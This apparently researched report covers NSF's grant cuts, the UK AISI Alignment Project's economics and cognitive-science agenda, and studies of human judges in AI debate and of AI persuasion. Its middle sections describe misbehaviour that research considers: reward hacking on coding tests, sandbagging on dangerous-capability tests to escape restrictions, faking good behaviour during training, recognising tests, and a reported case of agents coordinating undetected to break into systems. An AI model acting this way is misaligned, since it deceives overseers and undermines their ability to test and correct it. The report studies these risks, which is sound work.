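Meanwhile, NSF had started to cancel existing grants. By 21 May it had terminated 1,752 of them, worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* by the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA). COSSA lobbies for the social sciences, but its figures come from NSF's own list. The Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences lost 320 grants worth $91 million, which was 18% of the terminated grants but under 7% of their value. The education directorate lost $888 million. COSSA's figures are by directorate and do not show how many ReDDDoT awards were terminated.

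NSF (2025) explained that it had to spend taxpayers' money efficiently and could not fund work that did not match its priorities. The grants it had ended included some on diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice, and misinformation. With some exceptions, it would no longer support research that limited its benefits to particular groups. It would also stop supporting efforts to combat misinformation if they might infringe Americans' freedom of speech. Sources told the journal Science that a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz and Republican committee staff had driven the terminations (The California Tech, *More Funding Cuts and Uncertainty at NSF*, 2025). The staff had listed 3,483 grants that they considered ideological.

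These rules matter for AI safety because misinformation is a standard example of harm from generative AI. If an experiment tests whether labels help people recognise fake images, reviewers might accept it as psychology or see it as an attempt to control speech. ReDDDoT's project on digital content integrity faced the same uncertainty. A technical project on collisions between robots did not, even though it may also depend on judgments about what counts as harm.

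NSF did not require the usual public outcomes report for cancelled grants, so even nearly complete projects may leave no official account of their findings.

Courts gave researchers partial relief. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF to restore some grants involving University of California researchers, and NSF reinstated 114 awards. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* describes another case, in which scientific societies and other plaintiffs argued that NSF had acted unlawfully by ending grants with a standard phrase about agency priorities. The court refused to block those terminations while the case continued.

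### The plan to close the social science directorate

The administration then went beyond individual grants. In April 2026, NSF announced in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) that it would close the social science directorate during the financial year starting on 1 October. It would move the staff to other parts of the agency, along with continuing grants that matched the administration's priorities, "such as in behavioral and cognitive science".

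The request gives general reasons for NSF's choices, including a "constrained fiscal environment" and a wish to concentrate on technologies vital to the country's future, but its passage on the directorate gives no specific reason for closing it. There is no sign that AI safety grants influenced the decision. The directorate funds fields from anthropology to linguistics, and most of its work has no connection with AI. The administration was also keen on AI, requesting $655 million for it while proposing to cut NSF's total budget by about half.

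In August an NSF spokesperson said that the social science directorate had not shut down and that the agency was engaged in "prudent planning", but in practice the closure was already well under way. *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026) quotes a former programme director who described a hiring freeze and said that NSF was not replacing colleagues whose terms ended. On 17 August NSF released 12 calls worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational research, none of them from the social science directorate. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) reports that eight days later NSF dropped political science, public policy, cultural anthropology and several other fields from its graduate fellowships.

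On 9 November three scientific organisations and two researchers sued NSF over the closure of its social science unit. *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports their claim that NSF's unilateral decision violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. In the complaint, quoted at length in Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the administration was motivated by its view that these fields were "woke". They also say that NSF failed to consult the National Science Board, which oversees the agency. The White House dismissed the whole board on 24 April, three weeks after NSF announced the closure.

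### How much protection a law gives

Section 10398 does little to protect the social science directorate, because Congress imposed the duty on TIP. NSF could close the directorate and still argue that TIP was consulting suitable experts, though fewer would be available. Two of the eight programme officers named in the first ReDDDoT call worked in the directorate, and programme officers usually choose reviewers. The former programme director told McMurray that splitting up the directorate would make proposals less likely to reach reviewers who understood them.

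Congress had also tried to protect the directorate's budget. According to the complaint, it told NSF, in a report accompanying the agency's January 2026 funding, not to cut the directorate by more than 5%. But Congress usually fixes only NSF's overall budget in law and puts more detailed wishes in such reports. Even Wendy Naus, who runs COSSA and opposes the closure, thinks NSF has some authority to go ahead, although she says it is defying what Congress intended.

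Another weakness is that Congress can give an agency a duty without paying for it. It authorises programmes in one law and supplies the money in others, usually a year at a time. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, complains that authorising bills loaded NSF with obligations and "never sent the money". Widder also finds that the committees that set NSF's funding kept defending it while its standing with the executive branch collapsed. A protected line in the annual budget would probably help a funder of responsible technology more than another general duty.

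NSF's experience suggests that the wording of a call affects how well it survives a change of government. Terms such as equity and inclusion suited the administration in office in 2024, but NSF was removing them a year later. Describing the same speech software as a way to make products work for more customers might have attracted less hostility. But neutral wording has a drawback if it discourages researchers from asking who is harmed, and it would not have saved a directorate that the administration wanted to close.

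Behavioural and cognitive scientists could keep some support from other parts of NSF, and the former programme director was more hopeful about computational neuroscience because it fits the administration's plans for AI. Sociologists, lawyers and political scientists have less reason to hope for support. Research on how people judge an AI system's answers might therefore survive in some form while research on the institutions that use the system disappears.

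The immediate loss for alignment is small, since ReDDDoT funded almost none of it. The longer-term loss could be larger, because the social science directorate supplies nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in its fields, and alignment researchers who need psychologists or economists have to recruit them from those fields. A court could order NSF to reconsider the closure, but the agency has lost its programme directors and would need time to write new calls and find reviewers. Some researchers have already stopped waiting. Rhea Eskew, who studies colour vision at Northeastern University, told McMurray that he shut down his experiments and laid off his technician after a three-year grant ended in July 2026.

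## Economics and cognitive science in the Alignment Project

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out to recruit economists and psychologists for alignment research through the Alignment Project. It wanted to find out whether a theory of incentives, or knowledge of how people misjudge things, could help make an AI system do what people intend. AISI told applicants that it needed researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". Its earlier systemic grants had steered most applicants away from research on the models themselves, and RAI UK and NSF had mainly wanted other disciplines to consider how technology would affect society.

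### An agenda arranged by discipline

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* groups its research questions under eleven headings, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmarks, post-training methods, and AI control. AISI suggests that readers go straight to their own field. A specialist in auctions could start with the economics questions without first learning how a language model works.

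Economics and cognitive science are the only social or behavioural sciences with their own heading; law, sociology, political science, anthropology, philosophy and history have none. People in those fields could still apply, and UK AISI told researchers in governance, policy and international relations in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that non-technical proposals were welcome if they fitted the priorities. But the application form required everyone to choose the research area closest to their project, so a lawyer had to choose one written for another field.

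The timetable also suited some disciplines better than others. AISI suggested four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. An economist can write a theoretical paper in six months, but a psychologist who needs ethical approval and several hundred volunteers would find that difficult, and an ethnographer would still be at an early stage of the research.

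AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community underrated. This is more plausible for economics and cognitive science than for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which was already popular and had attracted far more safety researchers. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*.

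AISI seems to have most wanted newcomers from theoretical computer science. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), a message to users of a proof-checking program, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said a core theme of the project was bringing more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics, other theory and software verification into safety. He was writing for mathematicians, which may be why he left out psychologists. But the seven expert advisers UK AISI named are also mostly computer scientists, and they include a professor of psychology but no economist.

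Many of the alignment questions concern "scalable oversight", or ways for people to supervise AI work they cannot easily check. In one proposed method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Complexity theorists can ask whether an honest system could always make its case briefly enough for the judge to follow. Economists can ask whether honesty is the best strategy for winning, and psychologists can ask whether the judge will recognise the honest side.

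### Sixty awards

AISI received more than 800 proposals from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average award was £450,000.

In that first stage, applicants had 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist about a week after the deadline. The "research sponsors" who later helped shortlisted teams with their plans also judged these short proposals. An economist therefore had about a page to convince an alignment specialist that a theory developed for auctions or employment contracts applied to AI.

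The AI Security Institute (AISI) did not state in its announcement how many projects each discipline received. The table shows eight projects described by AISI or the winners' institutions. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the Stanford projects on misalignment and preferences, ELLIS Institute (2026) describes the project on tests, and Amii (2026) describes the two Canadian projects.

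| Project | Leads | Leads' main field | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | A system that judges the reliability of information and has few goals of its own |
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) | Economics | Rules and incentives for advanced AI |
| Precision optimisation | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Physics | Making the results of training more predictable |
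| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | Engineering | How training can produce a dangerous system |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi (Stanford) | Statistics | What data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Test awareness | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute) | Machine learning | Whether models can tell when someone is testing them |
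| Two projects on trustworthy and secure AI | Linglong Kong, Bei Jiang (Amii) | Statistics | Trust and security in advanced AI |

Economists lead one of the eight awards in the sample, and no cognitive scientist, lawyer or sociologist leads any. The sample is not a reliable guide to all 60 awards. AISI picked three of the eight to illustrate the range of its portfolio, which may exaggerate the share of economics, and the other five come from institutes and departments that specialise in AI or engineering. Still, the sample suggests that bringing in other disciplines often meant bringing in physicists and statisticians.

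Unsuccessful applicants could revise their proposals for a future round, but the AI Security Institute has since backed away from holding one in 2026, without giving a reason. A long gap would probably do the most harm in fields new to alignment. A machine-learning researcher can apply to several other funders, but an economist whose first proposal failed may return to research outside alignment.

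### Contracts with gaps

Economists have spent decades on a problem much like alignment. A "principal", such as an employer, wants an "agent", such as an employee, to act on their behalf. The agent has their own interests, and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. A contract helps, but nobody can write one that covers every situation, so economists call real contracts incomplete.

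In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, argued that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete in the same way as contracts. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. Its designers never mentioned vases, so the robot knocks it over. A removal worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, knowing that people value their belongings and that a court could award damages. Courts also read unwritten terms into contracts, such as a duty to take reasonable care.

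Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need some way of drawing on the background of law and custom that the economists' contracts rely on. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI recommends their paper to applicants, so the lack of a heading for law or sociology, the fields that study this background, looks like an oversight.

The vase is a less worrying example now than it was in 2018, because current language models have learned that people don't want their vases broken. But a system that has learned a custom may still fail to follow it if its training rewarded something else.

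### Rewarding what can be measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how rewarding an agent for the tasks a principal can measure can lead the agent to neglect the tasks the principal can't. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may neglect what the tests leave out.

Suppose a programmer has 10 hours to divide between writing features, *x*, and checking that they are secure, *y*. The employer can count the features but cannot see how carefully the programmer checked them. The software is worth *x* × *y* to the employer, so it is worthless if either is zero.

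- If the employer pays only for features, the programmer spends 10 hours on them and none on checking. The software is worth 10 × 0 = 0.
- If the programmer divides the time evenly, it is worth 5 × 5 = 25, the highest value possible.

A smaller bonus would do less damage. If the programmer takes pride in the work and would choose the even split without a bonus, but a bonus of size *b* moves *b* hours from checking to features, the software is worth (5 + *b*)(5 − *b*), or 25 − *b*². A bonus of 1 reduces its value to 24, a bonus of 3 to 16, and a bonus of 5 to nothing, so the best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom showed more generally that a fixed wage can work better than performance pay when important parts of a job are hard to measure. They also suggested giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

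When a developer trains a coding model by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests, the reward is for *x*. The model may learn to recognise the tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. Developers often also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This resembles keeping the bonus small, and it works only if the earlier behaviour was reasonably good.

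### Where an AI system differs from an employee

An employer can set an employee's pay but has to take their character more or less as it is, whereas a developer can change what an AI system is inclined to do. This could make the problem much easier, because a programmer who cared about *x* × *y* would need no bonus. But the developer has to instill that aim through training, and if only *x* can be measured, training may produce a system that pursues *x* instead, so the multitask problem can reappear within the training process.

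UK AISI also notes that a system that knows it is in training may behave well only to avoid having its goals changed. Standard economic models do not cover this because they rarely let the principal change the agent's goals in response to what the agent does.

AI systems may also be able to do far more damage than the agents in most economic models. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that paying an agent a fixed share of the output protects a principal who does not know everything the agent could do. Suppose the share is half, and the principal knows of one method that produces £100 and costs the agent £20 in effort, leaving the agent £30 better off. The agent would choose a method the principal doesn't know about only if it left them at least as well off, so their half of its output must average at least £30. The principal receives the other half, and so also gets at least £30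 on average.

The guarantee holds only if no action could severely harm the principal. Suppose the secret method produces £200 half the time and causes £1 million of damage the other half. An agent who cannot be made to pay for the damage expects £50 from the secret method and prefers it to the safe £30. AISI asked economists to find the best arrangement when such actions are possible, given that most ways of preventing them also make a system less useful.

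Penalties raise a similar difficulty. *Alignment as equilibrium design* starts from the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. If an AI agent can earn 10 points by cheating and auditors check one task in 20, the penalty has to exceed 200 points to deter it. But an agent that can tell which tasks the auditors are checking will cheat on the rest, whatever the penalty. The ELLIS Institute's project on test awareness therefore matters to the economists too.

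### Rules for an AI with unknown goals

Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. A well-known example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders who bid less than the object is worth to them might lose the auction, and would not pay any less if they won, so it is best to bid honestly. The auctioneer does not need to know in advance how much each bidder values the object.

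The two economists originally planned to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences and to study what developers could achieve by making a system remember or forget. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper from September that credits the grant, addresses the broader question of what rules a person should set for an AI system without knowing its preferences or capabilities.

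Their theory relies on the fact that a capable AI model can deliberately fail a test, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weaker model cannot pass a test that is beyond it. A strong chess player can likewise choose to lose, while a weak one cannot beat a grandmaster just by deciding to.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order medicines, and the right order depends on information that only the agent has. In the economists' examples, the loss is the square of the error, so ordering five boxes too many gives a loss of 25 and ordering ten too many gives a loss of 100. The agent may also be biased, for example toward ordering too much. The hospital tests the agent before deciding which orders to allow.

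If more capable agents are also less biased, the hospital will want to give high scorers more freedom. A capable agent then has an incentive to show its full ability, which a weak agent cannot imitate. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this case the hospital does as well as if it could observe each agent's ability and bias directly.

If more capable agents are more biased, the hospital will want to restrict the high scorers. Those agents can avoid the restrictions by failing the test, so the hospital learns nothing useful from the scores. The best it can do is set the same limits for every agent.

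This is a concern for AI companies, which often require stricter safeguards for models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities. A model that wanted more freedom would have a reason to do badly on those tests. The theory cannot show whether a company's models want this, but it does give companies a reason to measure whether bias rises or falls as models become more capable.

Another result concerns oversight by a weak AI monitor that chooses how to reward a stronger system. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schemes from which the monitor, whatever its own bias, will pick one that leads the stronger system to do what people want. Neither system has to be aligned to begin with. But the monitor has to know the stronger system's bias, perhaps from reading its written reasoning, and finding that out is a large part of the alignment problem.

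The paper drew a lot of attention for a work of economic theory. Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows* reports that the paper went viral on social media, and connects it with an incident in which AI agents coordinated undetected for about three months and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. This attention shows that people want such a theory, but it isn't evidence that any developer has used it.

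### Whether the models assume away the hard part

A machine-learning researcher could object that the economists assume the difficult part is already solved. They write an AI system's preferences as a formula and work out how it will respond to incentives, but nobody knows how to read the preferences of a large neural network, or whether it has any that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

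Bergemann and colleagues anticipate much of this. They argue that an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how the brain makes choices, and that a designer might likewise influence an AI system without understanding its internal workings. Under their theory, the designer needs only some idea of what the system's preferences might be. Talk of preferences can also be shorthand for consistent behaviour, which they expect to become more common because consistent systems are worth more commercially. They admit that their examples are oversimplified and hope the examples will lead to "more serious empirical work".

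This is a good answer when the designer controls the agent by setting what it is permitted to do. If software prevents an agent from ordering more than 200 boxes, the limit holds whether or not the agent cares about it. The sandbagging result also relies on permissions, and it assumes only that the agent has some fairly stable aim that more freedom would serve.

The answer is weaker where the tool is a reward. In the economists' model, an agent adds the reward to whatever it already values, much as an employee adds a bonus to the satisfaction of the job. An AI system has no obvious use for a bonus, and the rewards developers give it during training change its inclinations in ways that nobody can fully predict. The oversight result therefore assumes that developers can already make a system care about the reward they choose. The paper makes the same assumption in another result, which Bergemann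 and colleagues present as a benchmark. That result shows that a designer could obtain any outcome from a group of AI agents if rewards were free and unlimited and each agent held suitably distinct beliefs about the others.

Alignment has certainly changed the economists' work. In much of mechanism design, agents only report what they know, but the agents in this work also act and can conceal what they are able to do. For the work to influence alignment in turn, a developer would have to change how it tests or trains a model, and that will probably require experiments. Economic theorists will mostly need partners to run these, while grantees in machine learning can run their own, as in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which also credits the Alignment Project.

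### Human error in the training signal

The case for cognitive science is more direct. Developers commonly train a model by asking people which of its answers they prefer and rewarding it for similar answers. If the people are wrong, the model learns to repeat their mistakes. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* examines how to get good behaviour from a model with more knowledge of a task than the people judging it.

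A developer can deal with random mistakes by asking more people. Suppose one answer is correct and another is wrong, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct one. A majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. But if the wrong answer sounds more confident, and this lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Adding judges makes the effect of a shared bias worse, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn to sound confident.

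AISI listed several possible remedies for psychologists to study. Developers could give more weight to judges who are sure of their answers, let judges discuss a case before they vote, or allow them to question the model. They could also give judges a weaker AI assistant, although people may ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. Each remedy could backfire. For example, judges fooled by a confident answer may be very sure of themselves, and giving them more weight would then increase the error. Only experiments on people can show whether a remedy's benefits outweigh its harms.

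AISI's own researchers make a broader case. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing the training data to supervising a finished system, and that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to its weaknesses. They identify five:

- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- People hold different values and dispute them.
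- They have limited attention and can check only so much.
- They are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise.
- They cannot verify work that is beyond their expertise.

This gives a reason to pay for social science out of an alignment budget, which the general argument about users and institutions did not. The reason is strongest for the first, third and last weaknesses, where better supervision would directly improve the signal that trains the model. It also depends on people continuing to provide that signal. As AI systems take over more of the judging, there will be fewer human verdicts to correct, but someone will still have to decide whether the AI systems judge well.

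Disputed values are harder to fit into the programme. In its questions for cognitive scientists, AISI assumes that each answer has a true quality that someone could in theory discover. This is reasonable for computer code, which either works or doesn't, but much less so for a chatbot deciding how frankly to speak to a dying patient, because well-informed people disagree about what a good answer would be. Voudouris and colleagues also note that AI agents lack the social norms and institutions that make it fairly safe to delegate work to other people. Philosophers, lawyers and sociologists have long studied disputed values and these norms and institutions, but the agenda has no heading for their fields.

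Duchi is a statistician, but his project, (Mis)aligned Preferences, is close to the cognitive science questions. Duchi, Van Roy and their Stanford colleague Ramesh Johari are studying what data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences. As Edelman and colleagues argued, choices alone do not show people's reasons. A user who prefers a flattering review of their business plan to a critical one may have wanted encouragement, or may have missed the flattering review's mistakes. Asking them a follow-up question a month later might reveal which, and so might having them choose again after they have seen the plan's main flaw. A statistician can work out how many such observations a developer would need, but knowing which questions people will answer honestly takes some psychology.

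## Experiments on people who judge and use AI

The case for studying human judgement within alignment is older than the Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made it at OpenAI in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), six years before Irving's institute, AISI, invited psychologists to apply for alignment grants. They wanted social scientists to run experiments on the people whose judgements train AI, a more specific job than most of the later calls described.

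### The argument from human judgement

Irving and Askell argued that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers who want an AI system to learn what people want have to ask people many questions about which action or answer is better, and train the system on the replies. In 2019 this method had worked mainly on video games and simple robotics, and was not yet a common way to train chatbots.

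The next premise is that people often answer badly. Some are biased in favour of their own group. Others lack the knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury was malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transport network for a city, are too complex for anyone to work out in their head. Irving and Askell thought a right answer usually still exists. It is the answer a person would give if they had full knowledge and unlimited time and had their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call this "reflective equilibrium". Irving and Askell admitted that real people might never settle on a consistent set of values.

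They then argued that developers cannot predict from theory how these errors will affect a training method. Suppose someone judging job applications is biased against certain names. If an AI system points this out, the judge might correct the bias, or might prefer a rival system that makes excuses for it. Training would reinforce whichever argument won, so the same method could reduce the bias or make it worse. Researchers can find out which happens only by observing people as they make these judgments.

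Irving and Askell concluded that alignment needs experiments on people, and that most safety researchers, who came from machine learning, lacked the background to run them. The case for the experiments is strong, but the case for having social scientists run them is a little weaker, because a machine-learning researcher could learn to design a good experiment or copy one.

### People in the role of AI debaters

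Their main example was debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge. Suppose the judge is choosing between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali. One system objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check one fact about passports instead of comparing everything about the two places. Debate is meant to make honesty the best way to win, because an opponent can expose a lie.

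AI systems could not yet debate like this in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. In one informal trial, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One debater had to lie, and each could show the judge a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won by forcing disagreements about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to invent details that quickly, but an AI system might not.

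In another trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, a judge without expertise misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. The researchers let judges ask questions throughout the next debate, and all of them identified the honest debater. Two informal debates prove little about debate as a method, but they show how much the outcome can depend on details of the design.

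OpenAI took up the idea at first. Irving and Askell's announcement for OpenAI said the company was hiring full-time social science researchers. According to *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, a team there spent the second half of 2019 working on ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts.

Language models soon learned to debate, so researchers no longer needed people to stand in for them. By 2026 people would have been too weak for the role. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was better than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, at changing people's views on social and political issues. Irving and Askell had worried that unskilled human liars would make debate look safer than it was. AI debaters reduce that problem, but researchers still need human judges to learn how people judge.

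### How well people judged AI debates

The early results were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. Debate did better in studies from 2023 and 2024, in which the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. The best-known of these, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), found that human judges outperformed AI judges and reached 88% accuracy.

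Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in consultancies with human advisers and judges, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Judges of a hidden story have no prior opinion about it, but people judging real questions often have one. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to judging real questions.

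Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. Each method had 448 sessions.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers.

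*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as "mirror life". About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

| Study | Help for the judges | Correct before | Correct after |
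|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser, wrong half the time | 61% | 60% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Chatbot | 55% (both groups) | 69% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Chatbot and arguments for both answers | 55% (both groups) | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser, wrong half the time | 51% | 49% |
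| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate worked better than a single adviser in both studies that compared them. It seems to help largely by protecting people from bad advice. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges kept a correct answer only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued against it. Debate had a clear advantage of 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views, but its advantage among sceptics was under five points and could have been chance.

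The improvement Carro and colleagues reported is less impressive than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and judging from the percentages, the basic debate experiment had only about 90 judges. Those judges also started ten points below the people who had a single adviser, so part of their gain may have been luck. The weighted vote did best, but the researchers calculated it by regrouping answers they had already collected. Judges' accuracy did not improve when they discussed a debate with each other afterwards.

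Recchia and colleagues' result is the most worrying, because participants would have done better by accepting every one of the chatbot's first answers. Those answers were right 75% of the time, while participants averaged 71%. Reading both arguments helped when the chatbot was wrong but did not significantly raise accuracy overall. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong.

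These results differ from the more hopeful ones partly because of what the judges are compared with. A judge can easily do better than an adviser who is wrong half the time, but as a model improves, distrusting it is more likely to lead the judge to a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 99 questions out of 100 correctly, and a judge catches its one error but also rejects 5% of its correct answers. The judge ends up with about 95 correct answers, four fewer than someone who trusted the model completely. That might still be worthwhile if the one error would have been catastrophic, so overall accuracy is not always the right measure of oversight.

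Irving and Askell had also hoped to find "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently beat experts. Studies have found little evidence of them so far. Recchia and colleagues found only a weak link between numeracy and accuracy. They also offered a bonus to any participant whose way of questioning the chatbot raised its accuracy on similar questions by ten points when the chatbot imitated it. Nobody earned the bonus, although one participant came very close. Carro and colleagues did find that confidence helped identify which individual judgements were more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate, the most confident quarter or so of judgements were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements.

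Government AI safety grants do not seem to have paid for most of this work. Computer scientists led Rahman's study, which received some money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team thanked a sociologist for early discussions. Recchia, a cognitive scientist, worked with computer scientists through his company, Modulo Research. Carro's team combined computer scientists with researchers from two neuroscience laboratories, and thanked a Brazilian centre for AI governance and the Kairos Pathfinder Program for funding. However, the team tested groups of judges partly because AISI had suggested this in its cognitive science agenda, so the agenda encouraged alignment research beyond AISI's own grants.

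### AISI's experiments on persuasion

AISI has worked with social scientists on much larger experiments about how AI changes people's opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reported the results in Science in December 2025. The team included AISI staff and academics from psychology, sociology and management departments.

Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in three experiments. They rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with one of 19 AI models. Each conversation covered one of 707 issues, and the model tried to persuade the participant to take one side. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

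The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by about 10.5 points in conversation, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message it wrote. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained after a month.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
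|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Picking the reply most likely to persuade, in open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the reply most likely to persuade, in leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

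Facts were more persuasive than the psychological techniques the team tried. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The extra claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself probably didn't persuade people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable ones. The team estimated that a model using every effective method at once would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

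For alignment researchers, the most useful part of the study is how the team picked replies. It trained a separate model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and had the chatbot send the one with the highest prediction out of at least 12 candidates. In open models, this raised persuasion but cut the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points, a side effect of rewarding only persuasion. Developers who reward a chatbot for answers that people like could cause the same problem on a larger scale.

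The findings also suggest a weakness in debate. If people are swayed by the number of claims, a dishonest debater might win by making more than anyone can check. Irving and Askell had asked whether restrictions on debaters would make debates easier to judge, and a limit on claims per turn would be worth testing. But people may respond differently when judging a fact than when giving a political opinion, so the findings may not apply to debate.

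Other findings are useful mainly for policy. The small effect of personal information suggests that regulators worried about AI in elections should not focus only on targeted messages. The team also made a small open model at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so safeguards at the largest companies would not be enough. These results are important, but the danger they point to is misuse, because a model that persuades voters on a campaign's orders is doing what its user intends.

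AISI acknowledges that it is also unclear how often people would hold such long political conversations without being paid. In 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using AI to manipulate people on a large scale. By June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* was citing reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations had begun using AI for two-way text conversations.

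### Whether alignment needs social scientists, or human participants

A machine-learning team could arguably run these experiments itself. Rahman and colleagues recruited participants through a commercial website, assigned them to a method and analysed the results with standard statistics. AI companies can also hire a psychologist for a few months without needing a public programme to bring the disciplines together.

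Knowledge of human biases can still change what researchers conclude. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered hard questions better than the people or the chatbot could alone, and suggested that skilful questioning had helped. Knowing that people tend to defer to machines, Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the chatbot knows everything they do, so the earlier result was a poor guide to supervising more capable systems.

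A good machine-learning researcher could have spotted this too. The example supports having someone on the team who knows the research on human judgement, whatever their job title. It is a weaker argument for hiring an ethnographer or a historian, because these experiments do not use their methods.

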